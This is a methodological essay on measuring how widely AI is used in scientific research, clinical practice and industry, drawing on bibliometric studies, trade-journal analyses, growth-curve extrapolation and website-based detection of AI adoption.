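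The gap seems even larger in agriculture, mostly because the studies use different categories. Hajkowicz and colleagues found AI phrases in 2.8% of agricultural and biological publications in 2021, while Castro-Torres and colleagues, who count plant science separately, put adoption below 1% in 2024. Databases also assign fields differently. The Lens uses the journal, so it would count a wheat-rust paper in a computer vision journal towards computer science. Semantic Scholar uses the title and abstract, so it could assign the paper to agriculture as well.

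The clearest disagreement is about medicine. Trišović and colleagues found that 1.5% of medical publications in 2024 used or customised a foundation model. If only about 1.9% of health sciences publications used AI of any kind, nearly four-fifths of those AI publications would involve foundation models. That is hard to believe, because many medical researchers use random forests, support vector machines (an older technique for sorting cases into classes) or neural networks they train from scratch. Hao and colleagues list support vector machines among the most common AI methods in the natural sciences.

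One of the two figures must be inaccurate. The foundation-model figure may be somewhat high because it includes computer scientists' work on medical images. But the discrepancy most likely arises because the foundation-model figure comes from the body of the papers and the other figure comes from abstracts. If using full texts tripled the count for the health sciences, as it did for medical articles in *PLOS ONE*, AI's share of all works would be nearly 6%, and foundation models would account for about a quarter of that share.

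For medicine, a forecaster could start from 3.8%, the share of 2024 works with a method whose abstracts the model labelled as AI. Allowing for the model's errors on abstracts raises this to nearly 5%, and tripling the original figure to allow for full texts gives about 11%. The 11% figure is less certain because it relies on unchecked labels from a single journal and because the gap between abstracts and full texts has been narrowing. The share of medical studies that use AI is probably between 4% and 11%, and a forecast should use that whole range.

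## Measuring spread across a field and over time

If 4% of medical studies use AI, every specialty may use it a little, or radiology and cardiology may use it heavily while most other specialties don't use it at all. The share is the same in both cases, but they lead to different forecasts. Researchers who write about the "diffusion" of AI may mean any of four quantities, which can change independently.

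A hypothetical field has ten journals that each publish 100 papers a year. In 2015, two of the journals publish ten AI papers each and the others publish none. By 2025, the same two publish 50 each and the others still publish none.

| Quantity | Definition | In the invented field |
|---|---|---|
| Share of papers | AI papers divided by all papers | Rises from 2% to 10% |
| Share of researchers | People with at least one AI paper that year, divided by everyone who published | Rises from 2% to 3%, if a small group writes most of the AI papers |
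| Breadth | How evenly AI papers are spread over journals or topics | Stays at two journals out of ten |
| Take-off | The year when sustained growth begins | 2018, if the share rose every year from then on |

The number of AI papers in the field rose fivefold, but eight of its ten journals had never published one, so the paper count alone would overstate how widely AI had spread.

The share of researchers using AI can also grow faster than the share of papers using it. Hao and colleagues report that AI's share of geology papers grew about 11-fold from 1980 to 2025, while the share of geologists using AI grew about 135-fold. In physics, the share of researchers using AI grew about 362-fold. The 1980 shares were tiny, so a few misclassified early papers could change these multiples a lot. An AI paper has 5.6 authors on average, and all of them count as adopters, including a doctor who only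 recruited patients.

### Breadth across journals

Duede and colleagues measured how widely AI had spread across journals by searching about 80 million English abstracts in Semantic Scholar for AI terms. They analysed 20 fields from 1985 to 2022. To build the list of terms, they started with a few obvious ones, used a program to find words that appear in similar contexts in arXiv papers, and had experts prune the results. The experts dropped "ML", for example, because it also stands for millilitre.

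The share of papers engaging with AI rose by 1,293% between 1985 and 2022, which is almost fourteenfold, though the study calls it thirteenfold. Since the share was nearly 9% in 2022, it must have been about 0.6% in 1985. Growth averaged only about 7% a year, compounded.

Duede and colleagues wanted to know whether this growth reached whole fields or only a few new AI journals. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure how unequally a country's income is distributed. For a field with n journals, sorted from the lowest AI percentage x₁ to the highest xₙ:

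G = sum of (2i − n − 1) × xᵢ / (n × sum of xᵢ)

Ubiquity = 1 − G

In 2025, eight journals in the invented field have a value of 0 and two have a value of 50. Only the last two terms of the sum are nonzero, so G = (7 × 50 + 9 × 50) / (10 × 100) = 0.8 and ubiquity is 0.2. In 2015 the two nonzero values are 10, and ubiquity is again 0.2. If all ten journals published ten AI papers each, ubiquity would be 1. Whenever AI papers are spread evenly over some journals and absent from the rest, ubiquity equals the share of journals that have them.

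Ubiquity averaged 0.15 across all fields and years. It rose in every field, especially fast in the last decade, which suggests that AI spread beyond specialist journals.

However, ubiquity tends to rise with the number of AI papers even if their pattern doesn't change, because twenty AI papers can appear in at most twenty journals. If AI papers were spread at random over many journals of 100 papers each, ubiquity would be about 0.09 when AI made up 0.1% of papers and about 0.48 when it made up 1%. Part of the measured rise therefore comes simply from growth in the number of AI papers. An analyst could remove this part by distributing each year's AI papers over the journals at random and comparing the result with the real distribution.

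### Distance from the rest of the field

Duede and colleagues also asked whether AI papers resemble the other papers in their field. They used SPECTER2, a successor to SPECTER, to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, with related papers getting similar lists. For each field and year, they averaged the lists for AI papers and for other papers separately, then calculated the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 when the averages, as vectors, point in the same direction.

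The similarity between AI papers and other papers in the same field was high, at 0.94 on average, but it fell in 16 of the 20 fields between 1985 and the end of the data. It fell by 4% in agricultural and food sciences, 6% in medicine and 13% in environmental science. AI papers in agriculture became 58% more similar to AI papers in computer science, the largest rise in any field. Duede and colleagues compare AI research to oil in water because it spreads over a field without mixing with the rest of its research.

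The 58% is probably too high. In 1985 few agricultural papers mentioned AI, and an average of so few papers is noisy, which lowers its similarity to anything else. The same effect would make the falls within fields look smaller than they were. But a fall doesn't prove that AI papers address different questions. An abstract on wheat rust that describes a convolutional neural network sounds more like computer science than one that describes inspection by eye, even if both studies measure how far the rust has spread.

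The claim that ubiquity grows when the two groups of papers move apart is weaker. It comes from a regression that controls for fixed differences between fields but not for time. Ubiquity rose and similarity fell over the same decades, so the two would be correlated even if neither influenced the other. The regression also seems to include the incomplete year 2023, which the researchers say they excluded. Its 741 observations match 19 fields over 39 years, but 1985 to 2022 is only 38 years.

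### AI's share of each research cluster

Journals are a rough guide to topics, because a general journal like *PLOS ONE* covers thousands of them. CSET, the Georgetown centre behind the arXiv-trained classifiers, groups papers by citations instead. A research cluster is a set of papers that cite one another more than they cite papers in other clusters. Studies of lameness in cows could form a cluster even if half appeared in veterinary journals and half in engineering journals.

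CSET identifies AI papers with a classifier, or with search patterns if the paper is in Chinese, and calculates the percentage of AI papers in each cluster. It then highlights clusters with at least 10% on a map of science. A forecaster could estimate how widely AI has spread within agriculture or medicine by counting the highlighted clusters in that field, and could see where AI is arriving by looking at clusters that recently reached 10%.

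CSET recommends using only clusters in which at least half of the papers have a label, because the classifier covers only English papers from 2010 onwards. It also recommends excluding clusters with an "age" above 20 years. Small clusters need caution too, because they can reach the 10% line by chance. If a classifier wrongly labels 2% of non-AI papers as AI, then among clusters with no real AI papers, about 6% of those with 20 papers would reach the line, compared with fewer than 1% of those with 50.

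Clusters can also change as AI spreads. If veterinary researchers who use cameras and neural networks start citing mainly one another, their papers may form a separate cluster. The map would then show one cluster full of AI papers and another with almost none, although the topic as a whole had adopted AI.

### Take-off and growth by field

Castro-Torres and colleagues date the take-off of AI in each of their 46 fields to the point after 2004 from which AI's share of the works that report a method rose for five years in a row. By this rule, most fields took off later than the broad domain they belong to, because a few leading fields raised the domain's average first.

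The rule is easy to repeat, but it ignores the size of each rise, so a field that rose steadily from 0.10% to 0.15% would qualify. If each yearly change were as likely to be a fall as a rise, about a quarter of fields would still have five rises in a row within twenty years. The rule also identifies growth late, since a field that began rising in 2022 could not qualify with data ending in 2024. The researchers' other date, around 2016 for most of science outside the physical sciences and engineering, comes from the shape of the curves and not from the rule.

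Their growth figures for 2005 to 2024 are more informative. The yearly rates in the table follow from the multiples.

| Field | AI's share in 2024 as a multiple of 2005 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dentistry | 23 | 18% |
| Medicine | 20 | 17% |
| Arts and humanities | 12 | 14% |
| Veterinary science | 6.8 | 11% |
| Control and systems engineering | 2.9 | 6% |

Every field except control and systems engineering grew at least fourfold. Seventeen grew more than tenfold, eight of them in the health sciences and only one in the physical sciences and engineering.

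These multiples tend to be higher for fields that started near zero. The share in arts and humanities grew twelvefold but was still below 1% in 2024, while control and systems engineering, which grew the slowest, had the second-highest share. Medicine and veterinary science both ended between 3% and 4%, so medicine, which had the larger multiple, must have started lower, at less than 0.2% compared with about 0.5% for veterinary science.

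That early lead may not be real. The language model may have labelled some veterinary abstracts as artificial intelligence when "AI" meant artificial insemination. If such errors added 0.3 percentage points to the share in both years, the true share would have grown from 0.2% to 3.1%, about fifteenfold instead of sevenfold. Before treating veterinary science as a slow adopter, a forecaster should read some of the 2005 papers that the model labelled as artificial intelligence.

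### Knowledge extent

Hao and colleagues studied breadth of topics instead of journals. They wanted to know whether AI papers cover as much of a discipline as other papers do, and called their measure knowledge extent. It works as follows:

1. SPECTER 2.0 turns each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, which act as coordinates on a map with 768 dimensions.
2. A program draws 1,000 AI papers at random from one discipline and averages their coordinates to find the centre, c.
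3. It measures the straight-line distance from the centre to each paper, p.
4. The knowledge extent is the largest of these distances.
5. The program does the same for 1,000 non-AI papers, then repeats the whole procedure 1,000 times and compares the medians.

In symbols, KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖. The samples are the same size because a larger one would be more likely to include an unusual paper. Hao and colleagues took this idea from "cognitive extent", a measure that Milojević describes in work published by the OECD. Cognitive extent is the number of different phrases among 10,000 phrases from the titles of about 3,000 articles.

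The median knowledge extent of AI papers was 4.63% smaller than that of other papers. AI papers had the smaller extent in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The difference persisted when the researchers used another measure of distance, reduced the number of dimensions, or restricted the data to papers in Web of Science.

Hao and colleagues call this a 4.63% shrinkage in the "volume" of topics studied, but they measured a distance, not the number of topics. The distance also depends on a single paper, so a sample with 999 papers on wheat rust and one on medieval ploughs could have a larger extent than one spread over all of modern agronomy. The researchers partly answer this objection with a second measure, entropy, which is higher when papers are spread more evenly over the map. Entropy was also lower for AI papers.

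A more serious problem is that the classifier selected the AI papers by their wording, and SPECTER also uses wording to place papers on the map. Papers chosen for their shared vocabulary will probably lie closer together than papers chosen without regard to vocabulary. Studies that use microscopes might also have a smaller extent than studies that don't, but that wouldn't show that microscopes had narrowed biology. Hao and colleagues compared AI with nanotechnology when they studied citations. The same comparison for knowledge extent would show whether the contraction is specific to AI.

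The result also doesn't show that any field has narrowed. It compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers are 0.75% of the total. Adding a narrow group of papers to a field doesn't remove the others. The field would narrow only if scientists gave up other topics to work on the ones that suit AI. An analyst would have to track the breadth of whole fields over time to detect that.

The researchers suggest that AI draws scientists towards topics with plentiful data. Topics with a larger share of AI papers tended to use words such as "data" and "dataset" more often in titles and abstracts. The correlation was 0.24 up to 2014, 0.36 from 2015 to 2022 and 0.43 after that. The suggestion is plausible, but AI papers use those words more than most papers do, so they would be common in a topic with many AI papers even if its data were no more plentiful.

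Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cite one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. Their score is the share of possible citations among the citing papers that actually occur. Ten papers could have 45 citations among them, so nine would give a score of 20%. They see a "lonely crowd" around popular topics. But the number of possible citations grows roughly with the square of the number of citing papers, so well-cited works tend to score lower, and AI papers receive about twice as many citations a year as others. The papers that cite an AI paper also span a 3.46% wider range of topics. A surgeon and a soil scientist who use the same neural network have little reason to cite each other, so a low score may partly be a sign that AI is spreading across fields.

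No formal critique of the study seems to have appeared, but other work complicates its conclusion. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for creativity, a measure that combines novelty with citations. Both results can be true, because each paper may combine ideas in an unusual way while the papers as a group stay close together. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Gans in which AI of limited ability encourages scientists to work in familiar areas, and only more capable AI leads them to explore. If the models are right, the contraction may not continue, because it was measured mainly on older methods. However, Hao and colleagues found the same pattern in papers published since 2023, though they call that evidence preliminary.

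The similarity of AI papers matters partly because they may share errors, which don't average out across studies as random errors do. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* includes a simulation that assumes AI produces more studies but makes their errors more alike. In the simulation, knowledge peaks at an intermediate level of AI use. This illustrates the danger, but the result follows largely from the simulation's assumptions.

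### Does AI advance careers?

Hao and colleagues also found that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't and receive 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who use AI become project leaders after 7.33 years on average, compared with 8.70 years for those who don't. The study counts scientists as project leaders once they are the last-named author on a paper. Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) reports that in physics, scientists who use AI receive 183 citations a year and those who don't receive 51. As its title shows, journalists have read these differences as effects of AI.

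Much of the difference could arise even if AI had no effect. The study classifies scientists by whether they have published an AI paper, and people who publish more have more chances to do so. Suppose half of all scientists write 5 papers each and half write 50, and every paper has a 1% chance of using AI. About 5% of the first group and 40% of the second would be classified as AI scientists. They would average 45 papers each, twice the average of 22.5 for the others.

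To test this, the researchers compared 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar citation counts up to then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users received 24.45% more citations. Among scientists matched on early productivity, AI users published 9.61% more papers, about a twentieth of the original advantage in papers.

Even these smaller differences may overstate AI's effect. The comparison group contains only people who never used AI. This tends to exclude those who later became very productive, since each additional paper was another chance to use it. The matching also can't account for ambition, well-funded laboratories or helpful co-authors. Hao and colleagues write in the supplement that adopting AI "itself contributes" to the advantage, but concede in the main text that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

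Another weakness of the result on promotion is that the records follow recent scientists for less time. A scientist who started in 2015 is recorded as becoming a project leader only if it happened within ten years, while one who started in 1985 could take thirty. Most AI users started recently, so their recorded waiting times would be shorter even if AI had no effect. Comparing people who started in the same year would avoid this. The study also reports that AI users are more likely to become project leaders, but the statistical support is weak. The p-values are below 0.2 in only four of the six disciplines, and researchers usually require 0.05.

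For a forecaster, whether AI actually helps scientists' careers matters less than whether they believe it does. If young researchers believe it, more of them will use AI.

### Extrapolating the trend

Forecasters often turn a measured rise into a yearly growth rate and extend it. In the first version of their study, Trišović and colleagues put the use of foundation models at 0.03% of publications in 2015 and 1.4% in 2024. The yearly growth rate over those nine years is:

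(1.4 / 0.03)^(1/9) − 1 = 46.7^(1/9) − 1 = 53%

Because the 0.03% is rounded, the true growth rate could be anywhere from 51% to 56%. At 53% a year, the share would reach 18% in 2030 and 100% in 2034. Growth must slow before then, but the data don't show when.

An S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, builds in the slowdown:

Share = K / (1 + e^(−r × (t − m)))

Here K is the ceiling, r sets the speed of growth, t is the year and m is the year when the share reaches half the ceiling. All the curves in the table pass through 0.03% in 2015 and 1.4% in 2024.

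| Curve | 2027 | 2030 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 5% | 3.0% | 4.3% | 4.9% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 20% | 4.3% | 10% | 17% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100% | 4.9% | 16% | 51% |
| Constant growth of 53% | 5.0% | 18% | 100% |

A measurement from the middle of the period could rule out the straight line, which gives 0.79% for 2020, while the other curves give between 0.25% and 0.29%. But constant growth and the logistic curve with a 20% ceiling differ by less than 0.01 percentage points in 2020, far less than the error in any of these studies. Forecasters therefore can't determine the ceiling from publication records while the share is still small. They have to estimate it another way, for example by asking what share of a field's studies involve images or large data sets that AI could analyse.

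Castro-Torres and colleagues see no sign of stagnation in any field. But growth was slowest in control and systems engineering, where AI was already common, and the curves for mathematics and energy are not exponential. This hints at saturation, though those fields may differ from medicine in other ways.

Forecasts of AI's share also depend on the starting year. Hao and colleagues found that the share grew faster from 2015 to 2022 than before, and faster again from 2023. A forecast using a single growth rate from the years before 2015 would have been too low for 2025, while using only the years since 2023 would require assuming that the recent faster growth will continue.

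Publication delays hide the latest changes. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, AI's share of papers began growing faster only after a delay, which Hao and colleagues attribute partly to the time peer review takes. A new method could therefore spread quickly through laboratories for a year or more before publication records show it.

Data for the most recent year are also incomplete, which is why Duede and colleagues excluded 2023. Castro-Torres and colleagues kept 2024, although they downloaded their data in February 2025. Suppose a database has indexed 85% of the latest year's AI papers but only 75% of the others. A true AI share of 4% would appear as 4.5%. If the share had been 3.2% the year before, the apparent growth would be 41% instead of 25%. Analysts can estimate this error by keeping each year's download and checking how much the figures for its final year change in the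 next download.

Shifts in vocabulary can also change the shape of the curve, as the narrowing gap between abstracts and full texts in *PLOS ONE* suggests. Sampling full texts each year would help distinguish this effect from real saturation.

No one seems to have checked a published forecast of AI's share of publications against later data, but CSIRO's figures allow a rough test. CSIRO put the share at 3% for 2017 and 5.3% for 2021. This implies growth of 15% a year, which would give 6.1% for 2022. CSIRO's actual figure by September 2022 was about 5.7%. The difference is small, but the test is an easy one because it projects only one year ahead, and the data for that year were incomplete.

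A better test of forecasting would fit several curves to the data up to 2019 and compare their predictions with the data from 2020 to 2024. The forecaster should use a copy of the database downloaded in early 2020, if one survives, because later copies include papers and corrections added since. A new forecast should specify the database, the labelling method and the denominator so that others can check it later.

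## From published research to practical use: clinical papers and trade journals

A forecast of AI's share of publications covers research, not practical use. A hospital's radiologists can test a program that finds bleeding on brain scans, publish the results and never use the program in patient care. Such a test needs only stored scans and the diagnoses doctors made at the time. To use the program every day, the hospital also has to pay for it, connect it to the image archive, train staff and watch for errors. A paper on the program's accuracy may not mention any of these steps.

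The number of papers about a program could fall while more hospitals are starting to use it, because the first hospital to adopt it has something new to publish but the fiftieth usually doesn't.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Maturity Framework for Operationalizing Machine Learning Applications in Health Care*, cite an estimate that fewer than 10% of machine-learning studies in medicine have led to use in clinics. They searched four databases for accounts of how health organisations run, monitor and update machine-learning models. Of the 2,712 records they found, only 19 studies qualified. Even these include work far from use with patients, such as a proof of concept built on a public set of heart-disease data.

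Li and colleagues rated 13 of the 19 systems as fully mature, meaning that the model's performance is continuously monitored and the model is retrained on new data. This rating measures automation more than use. Oravizio, a Finnish medical device that predicts the risks of joint replacement surgery, got the lowest rating, while at least one of three studies that describe only a prototype or proof of concept got the highest. The total of 19 is also a poor guide to how many hospitals run such models, because the people who maintain hospital software rarely write papers about it.

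### Finding papers on AI in clinical use

Some abstracts show that a model has moved beyond research, and a classifier can identify them. Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, used a set of classifiers that Zhang and colleagues had built from a version of BERT for PubMed abstracts. One of these, the maturity classifier, accepts a paper if its model has regulatory approval or is in active clinical use. Its developers trained it on 2,500 labelled abstracts from 1998 to 2020 and validated it on 2,494 newer ones. Its accuracy was above 99% and its sensitivity (recall) was above 97%.

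Before applying it, Chen and colleagues searched Medline for AI terms and used another classifier to keep papers on models whose output could directly affect a patient's care. The table shows how many articles remained after each step.

| Step | Articles left |
|---|---|
| Medline search for AI terms, 1998 to January 2024 | 296,499 |
| The model's output could directly affect care | 6,188 |
| The model is approved or in clinical use | 510 |
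| The paper has enough data on patients and performance | 171 |

About 8% of the papers on models for patient care (510 of 6,188) passed the maturity step. The number that passed each year rose from one in 2000 to 140 in 2023. The 8% is in line with the estimate that Li and colleagues cite but does not confirm it, because it is a share of papers rather than models. One successful product can be the subject of twenty papers, and a model can enter clinical use years after the only paper about it.

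When few papers qualify, even an accurate classifier's selections can include many errors. If this one wrongly accepted 1% of the papers on immature models, about 57 of the 510 it selected would be errors. Chen and colleagues checked every selected study by hand, which should catch most of these errors but can't recover papers the classifiers missed.

The definition is also broader than practical use, because a regulator can approve a device that no hospital buys. The 171 studies compare AI with doctors or other practitioners on the same cases. A hospital that routinely used a program would have little reason to collect separate diagnoses from its doctors, so many of these papers probably describe evaluations of a finished product.

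The programs in the 171 studies averaged 81.7% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for the practitioners. In the country or city where the developers built the program, the gap was wider, at 82.9% to 77.3%. Elsewhere the programs scored 74.1% and the practitioners 76.3%, a difference that chance could explain. A hospital that buys a program developed abroad may therefore see none of the advantage that persuaded the first hospital to buy it, which could slow the program's spread. The evidence is not very firm. The two groups can't include every comparison, because the practitioners' overall average is higher than their average in either group.

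Of the patient groups whose location was known, 28.7% were in China and 18.9% in the United States. None were in low-income countries. But all the papers were in English, so a clinic in Mozambique that screens patients with AI would not appear if it published in Portuguese or not at all.

Regulators' lists of authorised AI devices offer another way to connect papers with products. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes one, giving each device's name and manufacturer. An analyst could search the full text of medical papers for these names and record which hospitals tested or used each device, and when. This would find the radiologists' paper even if it named only the product and cited no AI research. The analyst would still have to read the papers to separate tests from routine use, and would miss programs that hospitals build for themselves. Companies also rename products, so the analyst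 would have to search for old names too.

### What trade journals add, and what their records lack

Trade journals can report what a scientific paper leaves out, such as which farm bought a milking robot, what it cost and whether the farmer is happy with it. Corrigan (2018), in *Making Implicit Methods Explicit*, examines the trade press as a source for research on the media industries, and values it partly because managers often speak more frankly to colleagues in their industry than to the public. Many trade journals are free to readers who make purchasing decisions, because advertisers want to reach them.

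The methods that work on scientific papers mostly fail on trade journals. An article about a milking robot has no references to trace and no abstract for a classifier to label. It often lacks a DOI or other stable identifier, which makes it hard to tell whether two records describe the same article.

Analysts therefore have to search the full text in news and business databases. Corrigan recommends ABI/Inform, which covers many trade publications. Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), in *Covering AI in Danish business*, used Retriever, the largest digital media archive in the Nordic countries. These databases also have gaps, because they offer only what publishers license to them and what a library pays for. The Danish team mostly searched print editions because several online articles were behind paywalls, and still had to drop 14 articles it couldn't open.

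Very little bibliometric research covers trade journals. The studies described here measure tone, framing or word frequency, and the most useful scheme for coding stages of adoption comes from a study of investor events. None of them provides a yearly count of the organisations named in trade journals as users of AI, the figure a forecaster would most want.

### Tone and framing

Vestergaard and colleagues studied how Danish media covered AI in Danish companies in 2025. They searched for articles with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the headline, subheading or opening lines, a word for business anywhere in the text, and a Danish place term. The search was deliberately broad, and of the 1,189 articles they coded by hand, 608 were irrelevant and 83 were duplicates of relevant ones, which left 498.

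The researchers judged the tone of each article from its headline and subheading and assigned it to one main theme. Overall, 47% of the articles were positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. Trade media differed clearly from national news media.

| | Trade media | National news media |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 54% | 38% |
| Neutral | 35% | 28% |
| Negative | 11% | 34% |
| Mainly about strategy and market position | 39% | 23% |
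| Mainly about regulation | 6% | 18% |

A negative tone did not always mean doubts about AI. In one headline the team coded as negative, an automation trade magazine warned that missed gains from robots were costing the construction industry money. The writer evidently thought builders should use more robots. The share of trade articles that express doubts about the technology could therefore be even lower than 11%.

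The codes for tone are also the least reliable part of the study. In a pilot with ten articles, all three coders agreed on relevance for 80% of them but on tone for only 25%. They reduced the scale from five values to three and did better on a second attempt, but they used the same ten articles, which they had already discussed.

Strategy and market position was the most common theme, at 33% of all articles. Only about 12% were mainly about operations and financial results. Companies that used little or no AI were the subject of 27 articles (5%), 21 of them negative. Yet only 42% of Danish companies used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat figures the team cites, so an estimate of adoption based on this coverage would probably be far too high.

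Other research suggests why trade journals rarely cover failure or refusal. Duffy, Prahl and Ling (2022), in *The inexorable rise of the robots*, used quantitative and qualitative analysis to study how trade journals frame machinery in the workplace. They found that the journals present its rise as inevitable, attribute it to the problems of human employees, and promote the idea that collaboration between people and machines will save companies. An editor who shares that outlook may well prefer a story about a new robot to one about a farmer who returned one.

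Advertisers can push in the same direction. Corrigan cites a 1990 survey in which two-thirds of journalists at farm magazines said advertisers had threatened to withdraw advertising over editorial coverage, and half said advertisers had done so. The survey is old, but a magazine that depends on a few equipment makers still has reason to be careful about criticising milking robots.

Trade journals can be useful for forecasting despite their enthusiasm. Corrigan describes how Napoli compared trade journals' predictions about the video recorder with how people adopted it. Advertising journals forecast its spread extensively and accurately, although they exaggerated its benefits to advertisers. Broadcasting journals did worse, perhaps because their readers had more to lose. A forecaster might therefore read the journals of both buyers and competitors, and trust their reports of sales more than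 their claims about benefits.

### Counting AI words over time

The longest series comes from Germany. In *Artificial intelligence trend analysis in German business and politics*, Dumbach, Schwinn and colleagues (2023) collected 1.07 million documents, dated 1998 to 2020, from five business magazines and two sets of federal parliament records. They tracked the relative frequency of 246 AI-related buzzwords, so a magazine that published more text in later years would not produce a false rise.

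A study comparing business magazines with parliamentary debate found that AI terms spread faster in the magazines, although discussion of AI in parliament increased notably in the last years of the period. The study describes this as faster "adoption" in business, but word frequencies measure only engagement with AI. An article about a company buying a scheduling program and a column worrying about one could both raise the count. General business magazines also have a wider readership than trade journals and probably carry fewer reports of individual installations.

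Dumbach's thesis, *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Industry and Politics* (2024), includes the German study and applies much the same method to more than 3,400 episodes of 29 healthcare podcasts from 2015 to 2021. Using 102 buzzwords, Dumbach found a trend towards AI there too. Dumbach and co-authors also gathered information directly from 14 small and medium-sized healthcare companies, seven in China and seven in Germany. The companies could describe their experience with AI, which can't be learned from word frequencies, though the sample is too small to represent the industry.

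News events also affect the amount of coverage. Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski, in *A topic analysis of German media coverage of AI*, examined 4,968 articles from 2018 to 2021 in high-circulation German newspapers and specialist news media, and found that coverage was strongly event-driven and fluctuated considerably. A much-publicised product launch could double the number of articles in a month when no farm or factory installed anything, and coverage could then fall while installations continued.

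### Coding the stage of adoption

Mucha and Seppälä (2022), in *AI Diffusion Monitoring among S&P500 Companies*, developed a method for tracking what companies have done with AI, rather than just their mentions of it. They describe existing methods for tracking the commercial spread of technology as insufficient and stagnant. They argue that surveys capture only one moment and that keyword counts don't distinguish plans from working systems.

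They tested their method on companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They collected 2,047 transcripts of earnings calls and other investor events from January 2004 to May 2019 that contained "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". Two people read the passages around these terms and gave each transcript one of three codes:

- Mentioning AI covers general remarks, interest and plans.
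- Piloting AI covers tests, and also acquisitions or partnerships with no details of commercial use.
- Commercial use covers AI in a product or in ordinary business processes, and also a launch in the near future if the speaker gives specific details.

The researchers gave each transcript the code for the most advanced stage it supported, and recorded the earliest date each company reached each stage. They had started with six codes but settled on three after two trials on 100 transcripts each, because executives rarely gave enough detail for finer distinctions.

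By May 2019, 40.6% of the companies had reported commercial use, 19.8% had reported a pilot and 30.0% had mentioned AI in general terms. One would expect commercial use to be the least common, since companies normally talk about a technology and test it before they use it. Mucha and Seppälä suggest that executives avoid raising expectations before they have something to sell. If so, companies disclose their work on AI late, and its early stages are the hardest to detect from public statements.

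The 40.6% figure could be too high or too low. It includes some launches that had not yet happened, and executives have reason to impress investors. It also includes companies that abandoned their AI, because the method never moves a company back to an earlier stage. But it leaves out companies that use AI and don't discuss it with investors. The estimate broadly agreed with commercial surveys by McKinsey, MIT and O'Reilly, but the researchers compared the curves only by eye.

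Trade journals could be coded in finer detail than investor calls, because a reporter who visits a farm or factory can describe the equipment in use. The table sorts invented sentences about cameras that use AI to detect lameness in cows into five stages. The last column gives the code each sentence would probably receive under Mucha and Seppälä's definitions.

| Invented sentence | Stage | Three-code scheme |
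|---|---|---|
| "In ten years no dairy farmer will manage without AI," a robot maker predicts. | Opinion | Mentioning |
| Hillside Dairy will switch on lameness cameras in its main barn on 1 March. | Announcement | Commercial use |
| Brook Farm has ordered six lameness cameras. | Purchase | Piloting |
| Oak Lane Farm is comparing the cameras' alerts with a vet's findings until June. | Trial | Piloting |
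| At Mill Farm the cameras check all 300 cows after milking, and staff examine every cow they flag. | Routine use | Commercial use |

Only Mill Farm is certainly using the cameras in its daily work. The three-code scheme would put Hillside Dairy in the same group, although its cameras are not yet running. If announcements are kept separate, an analyst can check a year later how many led to routine use, and that rate would itself be valuable to a forecaster.

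The only sentence that contains "AI" is the robot maker's prediction. Unless the other articles use the term elsewhere, a search for "AI" would find that prediction but miss the four farms. The search therefore needs to include product and manufacturer names as well as AI terms.

A coder should also record who made the claim. If the camera's manufacturer said that hundreds of farms use it every day, the sentence would describe routine use but name no farm, and the manufacturer would benefit from a high number. Such a claim belongs in a separate column until someone can confirm it.

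### From articles to a usable count

Companies send the same press release to many magazines, and some magazines print it as if a reporter had written it. Counting each copy would measure the company's publicity. Vestergaard and colleagues found 83 duplicates among 581 relevant articles (14%), even after Retriever's own filter had run. Trade articles often lack identifiers, so a program has to compare their wording to find duplicates. Corrigan suggests searching the web for key phrases from an article to check whether they come from a press release.

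Keeping one copy of each press release, marked as the company's own claim, is probably better than deleting them all. The Danish team excluded releases distributed by the news agency Ritzau, then noticed that a few described interesting cases of a kind that seemed underrepresented in the remaining articles.

An invented example shows how much the cleaning can matter. Suppose a database of farm magazines adds several titles between 2024 and 2025.

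| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that mention AI | 60 | 150 | +150% |
| The same, without repeated copies | 50 | 100 | +100% |
| Share of all distinct articles (2,500 and 4,000) | 2.0% | 2.5% | +25% |
| Farms newly named as routine users, in magazines covered both years | 20 | 22 | +10% |

The raw count more than doubles, mainly because of repeated copies and the added magazines. Dividing by the total number of articles removes most of the effect of the added magazines, as long as they cover AI about as often as the old ones. Counting farms instead of articles tracks practical use more closely, since ten articles about Mill Farm add only one user.

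The last row counts new names each year. A running total would rise from 20 to 42, which looks like very fast growth but could include farms that have stopped using the cameras. An analyst could contact a sample of the farms named in 2024 and ask whether they still use them. The yearly count may also slow down even if adoption does not, because a magazine that has already profiled twenty farms with lameness cameras has little reason to profile another.

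### Surveys and company websites as checks

Surveys can show whether a count from trade journals is roughly right, but their results differ too. Eurostat found that 42% of Danish companies used AI in 2025, while the Danish business organisation Dansk Erhverv found 70% in a survey of its own members. In the sources that Mucha and Seppälä reviewed, official surveys found AI use in 1% to 20% of companies, while figures from commercial surveys had reached 50% to 60% by 2020. A useful comparison needs a survey of the same kind of firm, in the same year, with a similar definition of AI.

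Company websites cover far more firms than any magazine. Pastor-Merino, Martínez-Barbero and Domenech (2025), in *Detecting AI adoption at scale*, examined the sites of 118,605 Spanish firms in early 2023 and again in early 2025. They cut the text of each site into short pieces and selected the ten closest in meaning to "Artificial Intelligence". They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to check whether each selected piece gave clear evidence that the firm used AI in its processes or products. They classified a firm as a user if at least one piece did.

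The share of firms classified as users rose from 3.52% to 4.80%. In 2025 it was 25.7% in information and communications, 4.7% in health and social services, and 1.7% in agriculture, forestry and fishing, down from 1.9% in 2023. The agriculture group has only 1,143 firms, so the fall amounts to two or three firms and is not evidence of a decline.

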